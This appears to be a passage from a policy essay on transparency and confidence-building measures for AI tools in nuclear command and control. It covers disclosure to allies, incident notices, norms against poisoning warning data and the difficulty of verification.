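NORAD is a joint command of the United States and Canada, and Britain operates a radar that supplies US missile warning data. Canada and Britain should know which tools help assess that data, under what conditions the tools are approved, and whom to call when one fails, but they don't need the test recordings or model weights.

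Rivals should see much less. If Russia or China learned that the launch classifier is approved for use with no more than one satellite lost, they would know that blinding two would force the warning centre back to its older software. Error rates, limits of use and test scenarios have to stay secret. The United States could still publish its principles, such as testing with tired crews, keeping a separate fallback, and having officials outside the programme approve each tool.

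Wehsener and colleagues rank such confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between states, by how much effort and cooperation they need. The easiest is for an official to announce that the United States will write testing standards for its nuclear systems and follow them. A harder step is to share those standards with allies and perhaps with adversaries. The hardest is for several states to agree on common standards and let inspectors check them. Technical experts in their study thought states could share standards without revealing sensitive methods.

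Perry World House adds that many AI standards and testing practices come from private companies and are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret programmes. It also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. This argument is more convincing for broad principles than for security tests, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it comes out.

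Wehsener and colleagues also list a norm against poisoning data that safety depends on. For NC3, this could be a promise not to tamper with the data another state uses to detect an attack. Each side would benefit, because a rival that wrongly believes it is under attack may launch. But military planners might want to corrupt the same data to hide a real strike, so the promise would be hardest to trust in a crisis.

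Incident notices have a precedent in a 1971 agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Russia inherited that promise, which could naturally be extended to include notice that an AI tool had caused a false alarm and that any aircraft taking off were responding to it. China is not a party to the agreement, but the House subcommittee wants a Pentagon report by 1 March 2027 on military hotlines with China and on measures such as launch notifications and data exchanges. That report would be a good place to consider AI incidents.

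The main objection is that nobody can verify limits on AI. Lin's point that satellite images cannot show what code a computer runs applies to disclosures as well as bans. Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), which is about AI in general, distinguishes inspections of a state's civil nuclear programme from checks between states that have agreed to limit their weapons. NC3 would need checks between states, and it is hard to imagine any government letting a rival examine the computers that warn it of an attack. Panda adds that the biggest obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

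Voluntary disclosure can still reduce misreading when the disclosing state wants others to believe the truth. A country whose bombers start their engines because of a false alarm has a strong reason to tell others the alarm was false. But a promise not to use AI to find submarines would be worth little without verification, because each side could gain by secretly breaking it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees American bombers preparing to take off and thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack. It believes that the United States would send a notice in 95% of false alarms and a deceptive one in half of all real attacks. By Bayes' rule, receiving a notice lowers the rival's estimate to about 0.5%, while receiving none raises it to about 9%. A state that starts sending notices therefore has to keep the channel working, because the rival could mistake a broken link for preparation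 for war. If the rival expects a deceptive notice before every real attack, a notice will hardly change its estimate.

Engineers could prepare for closer cooperation before governments are ready for any agreement. American and Soviet specialists once carried out Joint Verification Experiments at each other's nuclear test sites. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could test the same unclassified classifier on the same public data, without sharing their methods in advance, and then compare results. Each side would learn how seriously the other tests its systems without having to reveal which systems its own warning centres use.
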